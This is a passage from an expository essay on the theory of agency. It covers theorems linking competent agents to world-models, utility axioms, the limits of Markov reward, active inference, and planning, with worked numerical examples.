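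A detective, by contrast, succeeds only by keeping track of the evidence, so the regulating set has to pair different states of the detective with different states of the case. If there are five suspects and a witness gives two of them an alibi, the detective's notes change, and the corresponding belief shrinks from five suspects to three. Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicle falls between these two cases. Without a memory, it can distinguish little more than whether the lamp is to the left or the right.

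Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and his co-authors do not conclude that engineers must begin with a model. The observer chooses the interpretation map, as with other such maps, and also decides where the agent ends, which states are good and which regulating set to use.

The theorem also leaves open whether the model has to be causal. The consistency condition covers only the action the agent takes in each state. The example thermostat is never on at 21°C while it is in its regulating set, so a model in which heating has no effect at 21°C would fit its states as well as the true model. A regulator needs no information about actions it never takes, as long as its environment stays the same. To show that a system must have such information, we have to test it in a wider range of situations.

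### When the environment changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) take this approach by changing the environment. They represent the environment as a set of variables connected by arrows from causes to effects, with probabilities for each variable given its causes. An intervention changes one of the variables from outside. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy.

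The example of a person deciding whether to walk to campus shows why correlations are not enough. Suppose a barometer at home reads "low" on 40% of days, and it rains on 90% of those days and 10% of the others. The overall chance of rain is then (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.42. With the utilities in Section 1, walking is worth 5 − 10p when the chance of rain is p, and the bus is worth 0, so on ordinary days the person takes the bus when the needle is low and walks when it is high.

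Now a friend holds the needle at "low", and the person knows it. If the needle is only a sign of rain, the chance of rain is still 0.42 and walking is worth +0.8, so the person should walk. If the needle caused rain, the chance would be 0.9 and walking would be worth −4, so the person should take the bus. The records of needle and rain do not show which causes which, so two people could disagree about that, make the same choice every day, and choose differently only once the friend interferes.

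Richens and Everitt prove that an agent's choices can also reveal probabilities, if we mix interventions in different proportions and see when its choice changes. If the needle is still held at "low" and, with probability q, someone seeds the clouds, which makes rain certain, the chance of rain becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.42. The person switches to the bus when this reaches 0.5, which happens when q is about 0.14. If we did not know the 0.42, we could calculate it from the q at which the person switches, since (0.5 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) is about 0.42.

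Richens and Everitt's theorem generalises this. If an agent chooses optimally after every local intervention and every random mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the complete causal structure and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. A local intervention changes a variable regardless of the values of the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. If the agent has some regret, its policies determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. This model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to work out policies with low regret.

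The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that matter to its utility. Walking to campus meets this condition because it does not change the weather, but a robot moving an apple does not.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves. Otherwise there would be nothing to adapt to.
- The agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe.
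- The agent's utility function is known.

The theorem also does not hold in rare cases where, by numerical coincidence, a variable has no effect on expected utility. For example, if one variable affects only the spread of another, and the agent cares only about the second variable's average, the agent's choices will not reveal the connection.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which change has occurred, as the person knew about the friend's hand on the needle. This assumption makes their result stronger, because adapting to an unannounced change is at least as hard and so requires at least the same knowledge. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To judge these patients' risks well without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce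 symptoms.

The result is surprising because the agent makes only one kind of decision, yet its policies encode causal relations between variables it may never see. But few systems could satisfy the condition of coping with every possible change to every variable. A bacterium that swims towards food, for example, needs to cope only with the changes that happen in its surroundings. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to need only part of the causal model. The restriction on what the agent's decision may affect seems easier to remove. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

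### When the goals change

Richens, Abel and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "get to the kitchen, then at the next step switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

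The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who can give the agent goals and see what it does can then estimate the probability p that any given action in any given state leads to any given next state. The error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

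For p = 0.7 and an agent that always achieves the best possible chance of success, the maximum error is 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.046 at depth 201. If the agent achieves only half the best possible chance, the maximum error at depth 21 rises to 0.205. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about its environment if its guarantee extends to very long goals.

To illustrate the extraction, suppose a robot's gripper picks up an apple with probability 0.7 on each try. We want to find this number without watching the robot try, so we give it a goal and let it choose between two ways of meeting it. It can show a green light and then succeed at most r times in 10 tries, or show a red light and then succeed more than r times. Each try has two subgoals, one for getting into position and one for the result of the grip. Showing the light adds one more to these 20, so the goal has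 a depth of 21.

An optimal robot picks whichever option is more likely. When r is 6, it shows the red light, because the probability of more than 6 successes in 10 tries is 0.65. When r is 7, it shows the green light, because the probability of 7 or fewer is 0.62. The switch at r = 7 gives an estimate for p of 7/10 = 0.7. (The paper's algorithm subtracts half a success first, which gives 0.65.) Every value of p between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce a switch at the same point, so a more precise estimate needs more tries. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the full set of transition probabilities.

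We can still estimate the probability from a less capable robot's switch, but less precisely. With δ = 0.5, the robot may show the green light as early as r = 6, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. It may wait until r = 8 but no longer, because the chance of more than 8 successes is only 0.15. Our estimate could therefore be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

### Agents with one-step goals

The error bound is uninformative when n = 1 because it requires dividing by zero. Richens and colleagues prove that any method would fail here, because the choices of an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve at the next step place no limits on the transition probabilities.

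Such an agent needs to know only which action is best for each goal. The robot grips if gripping is the best way to be holding the apple at the next step, whether the chance of success is 0.9 or 0.2. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of p. Longer goals make the agent compare the odds of different results of a single action, so its choices are no longer compatible with every value of p.

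Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave the agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the method still worked. At a goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, using longer goals, with a depth of 600 instead of 10, reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155.

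These agents planned with an explicit model they had learned, but the extraction method had no access to it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices. It does not show that agents built without a model acquire one, so support for that claim has to come from the proof.

The proof relies on our being able to set the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues avoid the ambiguity described in Section 4 by fixing the goal, while other methods avoid it by fixing the environment and inferring the goal. We can instruct a robot to succeed more than seven times, but we cannot give a salmon a list of alternatives to choose from. For animals like salmon, the theorem would apply only if we already knew that they could pursue many goals and which one they were pursuing at the time.

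The method recovers the environment's real dynamics, which the agent's behaviour reflects because the agent succeeds in that environment. If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, we can use the same questions to recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this version already assumes that the agent has a model.

### How causal the model has to be

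Transition probabilities are causal in one respect, since they give the likely results of each of the agent's actions, but they leave out other causal relations. Suppose each state of the environment includes both the position of a barometer's needle and whether it is raining. The transition probabilities may show how often a low needle and rain occur together after each action, but not whether one causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals in a familiar one.

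Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, identifies a further limit. An agent can be perfect at every goal in the theorem without being able to answer questions about what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, suppose that gripping an apple and scooping it up each work half the time. Both methods might work on the same occasions, or scooping might work exactly when gripping would fail. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether scooping would have worked on an occasion when gripping failed. This limit disappears only in a fully deterministic environment.

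### Chance, hidden states and memory

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state of its environment. Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that agents that choose at random must still encode their environment if their failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because the choice is between two options. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the red and green lights succeeds half the time whatever the value of r. This is always at least half as good as the best choice, yet p cannot be inferred from the robot's choices.

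Cifuentes also simplifies the goals by having the robot choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of counting successes in any order. With p = 0.7, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.34 and a single failure has a probability of 0.3, so the robot prefers the run of successes. Four successes in a row have a probability of 0.24, so the robot prefers the single failure to that run. These two choices place p between 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the one we got from 10 tries.

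The result extends to hidden states. Even if every state looks the same to an agent, the agent must still encode the transition probabilities to do well on the test goals. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains that, because the goals have no deadline, a blind robot can wander at random until it has reached the right position often enough to complete its tries, though it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. The only decision it has to reason about is the first, between the red and green lights, which requires only knowing p and doing some arithmetic.

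This depends on stating the goals in terms of the hidden states. If we state them in terms of what the robot observes, a blind robot needs to know nothing about the hidden states. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if the robot had to finish quickly. The result is correct, but it shows how much the information in these theorems can differ from what we ordinarily call knowing one's way around.

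Nayebi obtains a result closer to the ordinary idea by asking what an agent must remember. Suppose the robot can have either of two kinds of history. The apple is on the left with probability 0.9 after one kind and 0.1 after the other. If both leave the robot's memory in the same state, it must bet the same way after both. When the two are equally common, it wins half its bets however it chooses, whereas a robot that told them apart could win 90%. To achieve low regret on such bets, an agent must therefore have different memory states for histories that make different outcomes likely. Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average across the bets, while Richens and colleagues assume that it does reasonably well at every goal.

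The argument works only for distinctions that the bets test. A robot's performance on bets about apples can't show that it keeps track of the weather. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* raises a related point about the earlier theorems. In those theorems, the agent receives its task or a description of its environment as an input, and the observer recovers the model by varying that input. An agent that must work out its situation from experience gets no such input, so any information it has about the world must be in its memory.

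### Modelling as the hallmark of agency

In the philosophy of physics, *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, by Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, defines an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the result in later interactions. Modelling is therefore part of the definition of an agent rather than something derived from its competence. The paper calls modelling "the hallmark of agency" and holds that more complex models make more complex agents.

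One definition sets a very low minimum, under which a system models its surroundings if it sorts the data it receives into categories. At successively higher levels, a system has feedback between its models, draws on stored patterns from the past, and constructs situations it has never met in order to predict what would happen. The definition excludes systems that only interact with others or store information, and it does not require consciousness.

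Barzegar and colleagues deny that an elementary particle can be an agent, because it has no parts to organise information with. Yet they accept that a single electron could count as an agent if it sorted its interactions by its position and spin. They reconcile these claims by making agency depend on how we describe a system, so an atom may be an agent when we treat it as a collection of particles but not when we treat it as a single thing. They admit that calling an electron an agent is counterintuitive, and suggest that anyone who objects could raise the threshold for agency.

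A stricter definition seems right if we want to know what pursuing a goal requires. The current one requires that the sorted data influence what a system does next, but not that they help it achieve anything. An electron's later behaviour can depend on its spin, for example, but the electron has no evident way of getting its next interaction wrong. The account requires something like a causal model only at its highest level, where a system constructs situations it has not met.

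### What each result counts as a model

These accounts give different answers about the thermostat partly because they use "model" for different things.

| Source | What the system has to do | What its model consists of | Whether a thermostat has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Keep an outcome predictable without needless complexity | A fixed response to each state | Yes, if it is as good a regulator as possible |
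| *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* | Stay within a good set | Beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to it | Yes, and its beliefs differ between on and off |
| Richens and Everitt | Choose well after any change to the environment | Causal relations that its policies determine | The theorem does not apply, since it cannot adapt |
| Richens and colleagues | Pursue many goals with several steps | Transition probabilities that its policy determines | The theorem does not apply, since it has too few goals |
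| Barzegar and colleagues | Sort data and use them later | The sorting itself | Yes, if sorting temperatures into cold and warm is enough |

Adlam and colleagues hold that an agent must be able to construct a world-model. They cite both Richens theorems as proof that coping with new goals and new environments requires a model of the world. The theorems do support a link between flexibility and information about the world, but they fall short of establishing Adlam and colleagues' condition in two ways.

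Both results assume an agent that is already competent across a very wide range of goals or changes. They do not show that a system with one goal, in one unchanging environment, needs a causal model. The theorem about one-step goals shows that some perfectly successful agents need not know any transition probabilities. For example, a robot that only ever has to grip the nearest apple does not need to know the transition probability of 0.7.

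The model in these theorems is also contained in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the information is there, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. Suppose an engineer who knew that the gripper works 70% of the time gave the robot a printed list of which light to show for each value of r. We could recover the 70% figure from the robot's choices as before, although the robot had never built a model. Whether an agent could rely on such lists in a complicated world, or would have to consult a model when it acts, depends on how it chooses between actions.

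## What counts as a preference over outcomes

A robot with a perfect world-model could predict what would happen if it gripped an apple, but the model alone would give it no reason to grip. The theorems in Section 5 assume that the agent is given a goal or a utility function. Wherever an agent's preferences come from, something has to sort outcomes into better and worse. There are several ways to do this, some much more demanding than others.

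### Four grades of preference

The simplest preference is a set point, a target value for one measured quantity. In an example from *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a driver keeps the speedometer at 90 mph by accelerating or slowing down in response to hills, wind and traffic. Comparing the reading with the set point gives the direction and size of the error, which is all the error-correction equation in Section 2 needs.

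A success condition divides outcomes into successes and failures. It can involve several quantities, cover a whole sequence of events, or be met by outcomes that have little in common. For example, no target value for a single quantity could express "attend the lecture, or watch the recording by Friday". But a success condition alone gives no error signal, so a student who has done neither has to search or consult a world-model to work out what to do next.

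All failures count the same under a success condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid with a goal on one square and a fire on another. The task "reach the goal" does not distinguish walking into the fire from staying at the start forever. A ranking can put the goal first, staying at the start second and the fire last, so a system that can't reach the goal still has a reason to avoid the fire.

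A ranking of outcomes is often not enough to make a choice when results are uncertain. Suppose an icy route leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and into the fire with probability 0.2. Ranking the goal above staying put, and staying put above the fire, does not settle whether to take the route, but a utility function does. If the goal is worth 1, staying put 0 and the fire −1, the route is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the system should take it. If the fire is worth −10, the route is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the system should stay put. Both functions rank the outcomes in the same order and differ only in how bad the fire is. A system with only a success condition could choose by maximising its chance of success, but it would take the icy route however bad the fire was.

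### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences are equivalent to a utility function. The preferences must cover gambles as well as certain outcomes. Write A ≽ B if A is at least as good as B, and pA + (1 − p)C for a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate the four axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

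- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. An agent may like the apple and the banana equally, but it can't have no view about them.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. An agent that prefers the apple to the banana must also prefer a coin toss for the apple or chocolate to a coin toss for the banana or chocolate.
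- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p at which the agent is indifferent between B and the gamble pA + (1 − p)C.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. We can use continuity to find u. Suppose an agent likes the apple best and the chocolate least, and is indifferent between the banana and a gamble that gives the apple with probability 0.6 and the chocolate otherwise. If we set u(apple) = 1 and u(chocolate) = 0, then u(banana) must be 0.6.

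The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary. The function 2u + 3 gives the apple 5, the banana 4.2 and the chocolate 3. A fair coin toss between apple and chocolate is then worth 4 instead of 0.5, but the banana is still better. The ranking of gambles always stays the same, because the expected value of 2u + 3 is twice the expected value of u, plus 3. We can multiply u by any positive number and add any constant without changing any choices, but any other change would alter some of them. Squaring u, for example, keeps the three foods in the same order but lowers the banana to 0.36, so the agent would now prefer the coin toss.

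A utility of 5 therefore means nothing by itself, but ratios of differences between utilities are meaningful. The difference in utility between chocolate and banana is one and a half times the difference between banana and apple, whether we calculate it as 0.6/0.4 or 1.2/0.8.

### Whether the ranking must be complete

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them, even if it will never face them. Bowling and colleagues note that other versions of the theory drop this requirement. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that describing every goal as maximising a reward excludes goals that involve options an agent can't compare.

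An agent with gaps in its ranking can still act. Suppose a robot has no view about whether an apple is better than a banana, and still has none when someone adds a nut to the apple. (If it had been indifferent, the nut would have made it prefer the apple and nut.) It can pick either one, but a series of such choices can leave it worse off. The robot might swap the apple and nut for the banana, and then the banana for a plain apple. Neither swap goes against its ranking, yet it ranks the plain apple below the apple and nut it started with. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. Without that memory it may occasionally lose a nut, but it can still pursue goals.

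A minimal agent therefore needs only enough of a ranking to select an action in the situations it meets. The ranking must rule out at least one available action in at least one situation. Otherwise it would guide behaviour no more than the reward described in Section 1, which is zero for everything.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also challenges independence and continuity, arguing that biological goals are often minimal criteria, which can violate both axioms. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible, provided that on average it does not lose water. At site A it gains 1 unit of food and its water does not change. At site B it gains 3 units of food but loses 1 unit of water, and at site C it gains no food but 1 unit of water. The animal prefers A to B because B fails the water condition. Now suppose it must choose between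 two coin tosses, one between A and C and the other between B and C. The first gives an average of 0.5 units of food and 0.5 units of water, and the second gives an average of 1.5 units of food and no change in water. Both meet the condition, so the animal prefers the toss with B, even though it prefers A to B, and this violates independence.

The reversal depends on applying the condition to averages. An animal that can't survive losing a unit of water would die half the time if it let the coin decide between B and C, whatever the average. The example shows that a system can have a clear goal without satisfying the axioms, but it is less clear that animals have goals that depend on averages.

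Transitivity is harder to do without. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't choose from all three without rejecting an option it prefers to the one it picks.

### Combining goals with one another and with knowledge

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) identifies two properties that motivate most formal accounts of goals, but doesn't offer these properties as a definition. Goals control rational behaviour, so someone who wants to run the Boston marathon will train, eat well and turn up on the day. Goals also combine with one another and with knowledge. A runner who also wants to avoid injury will increase the distance gradually, and will start stretching after learning that it helps. Researchers test for this kind of flexibility by making a reward worthless and then checking whether an animal still works for it.

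Combining two goals can require different behaviour from averaging the behaviours that serve each one. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and sometimes the big cheese and a small pink one. If the blue cheese is 1 metre to the left of the straight line to the big cheese and the pink one is 1 metre to the right, the best path bends left for the first goal and right for the second. If the rat averages these paths, it runs straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a path, which might go to the blue cheese, then the pink one, then the big one.

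A system that stores only what to do, and not what the action is for, can't take that first step. Success conditions are the easiest to combine, since we can join them with "and", but utility functions are harder. Suppose a hard training plan scores 1 for running the marathon and 0 for avoiding injury, and a gentle plan scores 0.4 and 0.8. If we add the scores, the gentle plan comes out ahead, 1.2 to 1. Doubling the marathon scores makes no difference to someone who cares only about the marathon, but it changes the totals to 1.6 for the gentle plan and 2 for the hard one, so the hard plan now scores higher. To combine the two utility functions, we also need to know how much of one goal the runner would give up for the other.

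Abel and Ho compare the form and meaning of a goal to syntax and semantics in language. The form is the reward or utility function in which a system holds the goal, and the meaning is the ordering of policies that function produces. Two forms can have much the same meaning but differ in how easy they are to use. "Cook at home more" is a better starting point for planning than "eat out less", because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

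Changing the form of a preference can also accidentally change its meaning. Suppose our runner, who wants to finish in under four hours, earns a point for each minute by which today's time beats yesterday's. Improving from 240 minutes to 235 earns 5 points. Slipping back to 240 loses no points, and improving to 235 again earns another 5, so the best way to collect points is to alternate between the two times forever. Taking away a point for each minute lost fixes this, because the total then depends only on the first and last times.

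Goals also affect what an agent needs to know. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes someone planning a walk to the park. If the walker only wants to get there, all routes fall into one category. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass a favourite café and those that don't. The paper concludes that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a world-model arise together from a goal, instead of the description coming first. The example supports a weaker claim, that goals determine which facts are worth representing, because which routes pass the café does not depend on whether anyone wants coffee.

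### A goal that no step-by-step reward can express

Reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error, usually represents a goal as rewards that the agent receives at each step. According to the "reward hypothesis", "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be captured as maximising the expected total reward. A reward is called Markov if it depends only on the current step.

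For any single policy, some reward makes that policy optimal (Section 4). *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a simple example, which is +1 when the action matches the policy and −1 otherwise. Problems arise when more than one policy is acceptable. Suppose a machine packs shoes into boxes, filling the left slot and then the right slot of each box, and can put a brown or a black shoe in each slot. Always packing brown shoes is acceptable, and so is always packing black shoes, but packing mixed pairs is not.

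Let L(brown) be the total reward for all the left slots if the machine always fills them with brown shoes, and define L(black), R(brown) and R(black) in the same way. Later rewards may count for less. The reward for each shoe depends only on its slot and colour, and the colour does not affect which slot comes next, so the value of a policy is the sum of its left and right totals. The two acceptable policies together are worth

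[L(brown) + R(brown)] + [L(black) + R(black)]

and the two unacceptable ones together are worth

[L(brown) + R(black)] + [L(black) + R(brown)]

The two sums contain the same four terms, so they are equal. But if each acceptable policy were worth more than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger. Therefore, no Markov reward can favour matching pairs.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved this for an equivalent case in which the acceptable policies take a different action in each state. They also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They tested it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and such sets were more common when the policies within a set differed more from one another.

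One solution is to let the machine remember the colour of the last shoe. "Right slot after brown" and "right slot after black" are then different states, and a reward of 1 for a match works. Another solution is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can express more than a single reward can. For example, we could require the machine to pack at least as many brown shoes on the left as on the right, and at least as many on the right as on the left. Of the four fixed policies, only the matching ones pass. But a machine with a memory could pass without matching the shoes, by packing brown then black in one box and black then brown in the next.

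A utility function over whole histories has no difficulty with shoes, since it can simply give matching pairs a higher value. What Bowling and colleagues establish is the extra condition that makes a Markov reward possible. They call it temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a first step, and let A and B be two ways in which things might continue. For each t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for every A and B,

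u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The first step may shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues state this axiom in terms of gambles, so it doesn't assume numerical utilities. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy this axiom and the four earlier ones. A preference for matching shoes violates the axiom, because a brown right shoe is better than a black one after a brown left shoe but worse after a black left shoe.

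An agent that judges each step separately can still have goals, but it can't aim at a pattern across steps unless its current state includes enough information about the past.

### Preferences as expectations

Everything so far treats preferences as something an agent has in addition to its beliefs. Active inference, a theory developed in neuroscience by Karl Friston and others, challenges this by encoding preferences as prior expectations. It builds on the free energy principle, which describes self-organising systems as if they were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, define it for a system with model m as

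F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) || P(s | o, m)]

The first term is the surprisal of the observation o, which is high when the model gives o a low probability. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's working beliefs Q about the hidden state s are from the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give. It is zero when they agree. A system can reduce F by improving its beliefs or by acting so that it observes what its model makes probable. For example, an overheated animal can conclude that it is hot, or it can move into the shade. If its model gives a normal body temperature a high probability, moving into the shade looks like pursuing a goal, even though the model contains only probabilities.

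To plan ahead, an agent compares actions by their expected free energy. One component of this is risk, the KL divergence between the outcomes it predicts from an action and the outcomes it prefers. Suppose a person going to campus has a preference distribution of 0.9 for staying dry and 0.1 for getting wet. If walking carries a 0.8 chance of getting wet, its risk is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36

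and if the bus is certain to keep the person dry, its risk is ln(1/0.9) = 0.11. The bus wins, as it did in Section 1.

*Hierarchical Active Inference* equates the value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, so the agent needs no separate representation of value. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) also connects log probabilities with utilities. But minimising risk differs from maximising expected utility. Suppose a third way to campus carries exactly a 0.1 chance of getting wet. Its predicted outcomes match the preference distribution perfectly, so its risk is zero, and an agent minimising risk would choose it over the bus. An agent that used the log probabilities as utilities would choose the bus, because staying dry for certain is better than probably staying dry. The difference arises because expected free energy also favours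 gaining information, and an agent that might get wet learns something by finding out whether it does. The difference becomes negligible if the preference distribution puts nearly all its weight on staying dry.

### Wanting and expecting

We often want things we don't expect to happen, and we also expect things we don't want. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) uses this to object to predictive theories of the brain in which a single kind of state, prediction, serves as both belief and desire. A belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied by changing the world to match it. In these theories, I reach for a mug by falsely predicting that my hand is already there, and my reflexes then move my hand to make the prediction true. But a single state can't represent both where my hand actually is and where I want it to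 be.

Defenders of these versions answer that the brain can give the prediction more weight than sensory evidence, so that the mismatch leads to movement instead of a revised prediction. Yon and colleagues reply that giving one more weight means giving the other less. Suppose the prediction puts the hand at the mug, 30 cm away, and the senses put it at 0 cm. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined estimate is 27 cm. The prediction is strong enough to drive the movement, but the agent has lost track of where its hand is. People do keep track, since they can correct a reach when something disturbs it halfway. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same problem for theories of speech. Yon and colleagues also mention people with addictions who expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it.

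The main reply is that active inference models of decision-making do separate beliefs from desires. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) distinguishes these models from models of motor control, and argues that the decision models contain desires in the ordinary sense even if the motor models do not. In *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), beliefs are the probabilities an agent assigns to hidden states and updates, and desires are prior preferences over observations. An agent can therefore believe it is in one state while preferring an observation it has not yet made.

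*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) reports an experiment that supports this reading. Agents had to cross a three-by-three grid while learning how their moves worked. The researchers fixed each agent's preference distribution in advance. "Hard" goals put almost all the probability on one square, and "soft" goals spread it out. Some agents also had intermediate squares, meaning a different preferred square for each step. Ten agents of each of the four kinds made 200 attempts. All those with both hard goals and intermediate squares succeeded from the eighth attempt onwards, but they stuck to a single route. Agents without intermediate squares failed more often but eventually discovered all six routes and learned more about the grid. Whatever we call the preferences, they were a separate component, because the researchers could change them and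 leave the rest of the design alone.

The reply succeeds, but it gives up the more radical claim. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* describes active inference as giving agents a desired distribution over future outcomes, and a distribution that the agent desires but does not predict is a preference expressed as probabilities. Not all defenders separate desire from prediction in this way. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, and Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, hold that certain predictions function as desires because the system gives them priority. But even a prediction with priority has to resist evidence that would revise an ordinary belief. The roles of belief and desire therefore remain distinct, and a system that must monitor its progress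 towards a goal must be able to fill both at once.

### How far ahead the model reaches

Beni and Friston use the free energy principle to grade goal-directedness by temporal depth, meaning how far a system's model reaches into the past and future. A cup of hot tea cools towards room temperature at a rate that depends only on the present difference between them. They allow that this is goal-directed in a basic sense, but the tea has no model of what it might do. They say the same of evolution, which selects only among organisms that exist, though it can look as if it anticipates what they will need. A person who adds cool milk to her tea, however, expects that it would otherwise scald her. She may take a careful sip first, if what she would learn is worth the risk. For Beni and Friston, advanced goal-directedness requires a model of the consequences of actions the system might take. A thermostat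 would belong with the tea, because it responds only to the present reading.

This explains what flames and hurricanes lack, which the attractor account in Section 2 could not. The tea drinker's future, like the cooling tea's, depends only on her present state, which includes her memories and expectations, just as the robot's state in Section 3 includes its memory. That makes both the tea and the drinker Markovian, so Beni and Friston are wrong to distinguish them partly by calling the drinker non-Markovian. The difference must lie in what the drinker's state represents.

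A system with a deep model still needs a preference over outcomes to have a goal. A computer that forecasts the weather ten days ahead has a deep model but no goal, and it would still have none if it could forecast the effects of its own actions but ranked them all equally. A deeper model doesn't require a richer preference either. A maze-solving program may search a thousand steps ahead with only a success condition, while a child choosing between two cakes may look one step ahead and know exactly how much better the chocolate one is.

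## Choosing between actions: planning, stored answers and habit

An agent with a world-model and a preference still has to choose an action. The most direct method is deliberation as Adlam and colleagues describe it (Section 1). The agent tries out each available action on a separate copy of its world-model, scores the results, and performs the action with the highest score.

To choose how to get to campus, an agent has to model at least two options, walking and taking the bus. Chance events add more cases, since the agent has to model the walk in rain and in dry weather separately. The number of cases multiplies as the agent looks further ahead. If a robot has 3 actions at each step and each can turn out in 2 ways, there are 6 possible continuations after one step and 6⁵ = 7,776 after five. Adlam and colleagues allow some chance in the final choice. An agent can pick each action with a probability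 proportional to its expected utility, provided that the modelling and the selection are not entirely random.

Russell and Norvig's classification, which Section 1 introduced, sorts systems by how much of this procedure they carry out.

| Level | Example | What determines the action | Does it simulate its actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | A thermostat | A fixed rule applied to the current reading | No |
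| Model-based reflex | A robot vacuum that records where it has been | A fixed rule applied to the reading and the record | No |
| Goal-based | A robot taxi that must arrive by a set time | A search for a route that meets the condition | Yes, and it sorts the results into successes and failures |
| Utility-based | A robot taxi that weighs time, cost and comfort | The highest expected utility | Yes, and it gives each result a number |

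Russell and Norvig also have a fifth category, the learning agent. The biggest change comes between the vacuum and the first taxi. The vacuum has a simple model of the room, but it never works out what would happen if it turned left instead of right. If pursuing a goal requires deliberation, the vacuum doesn't qualify, even if it cleans the floor well.

### Replacing a planner with a table

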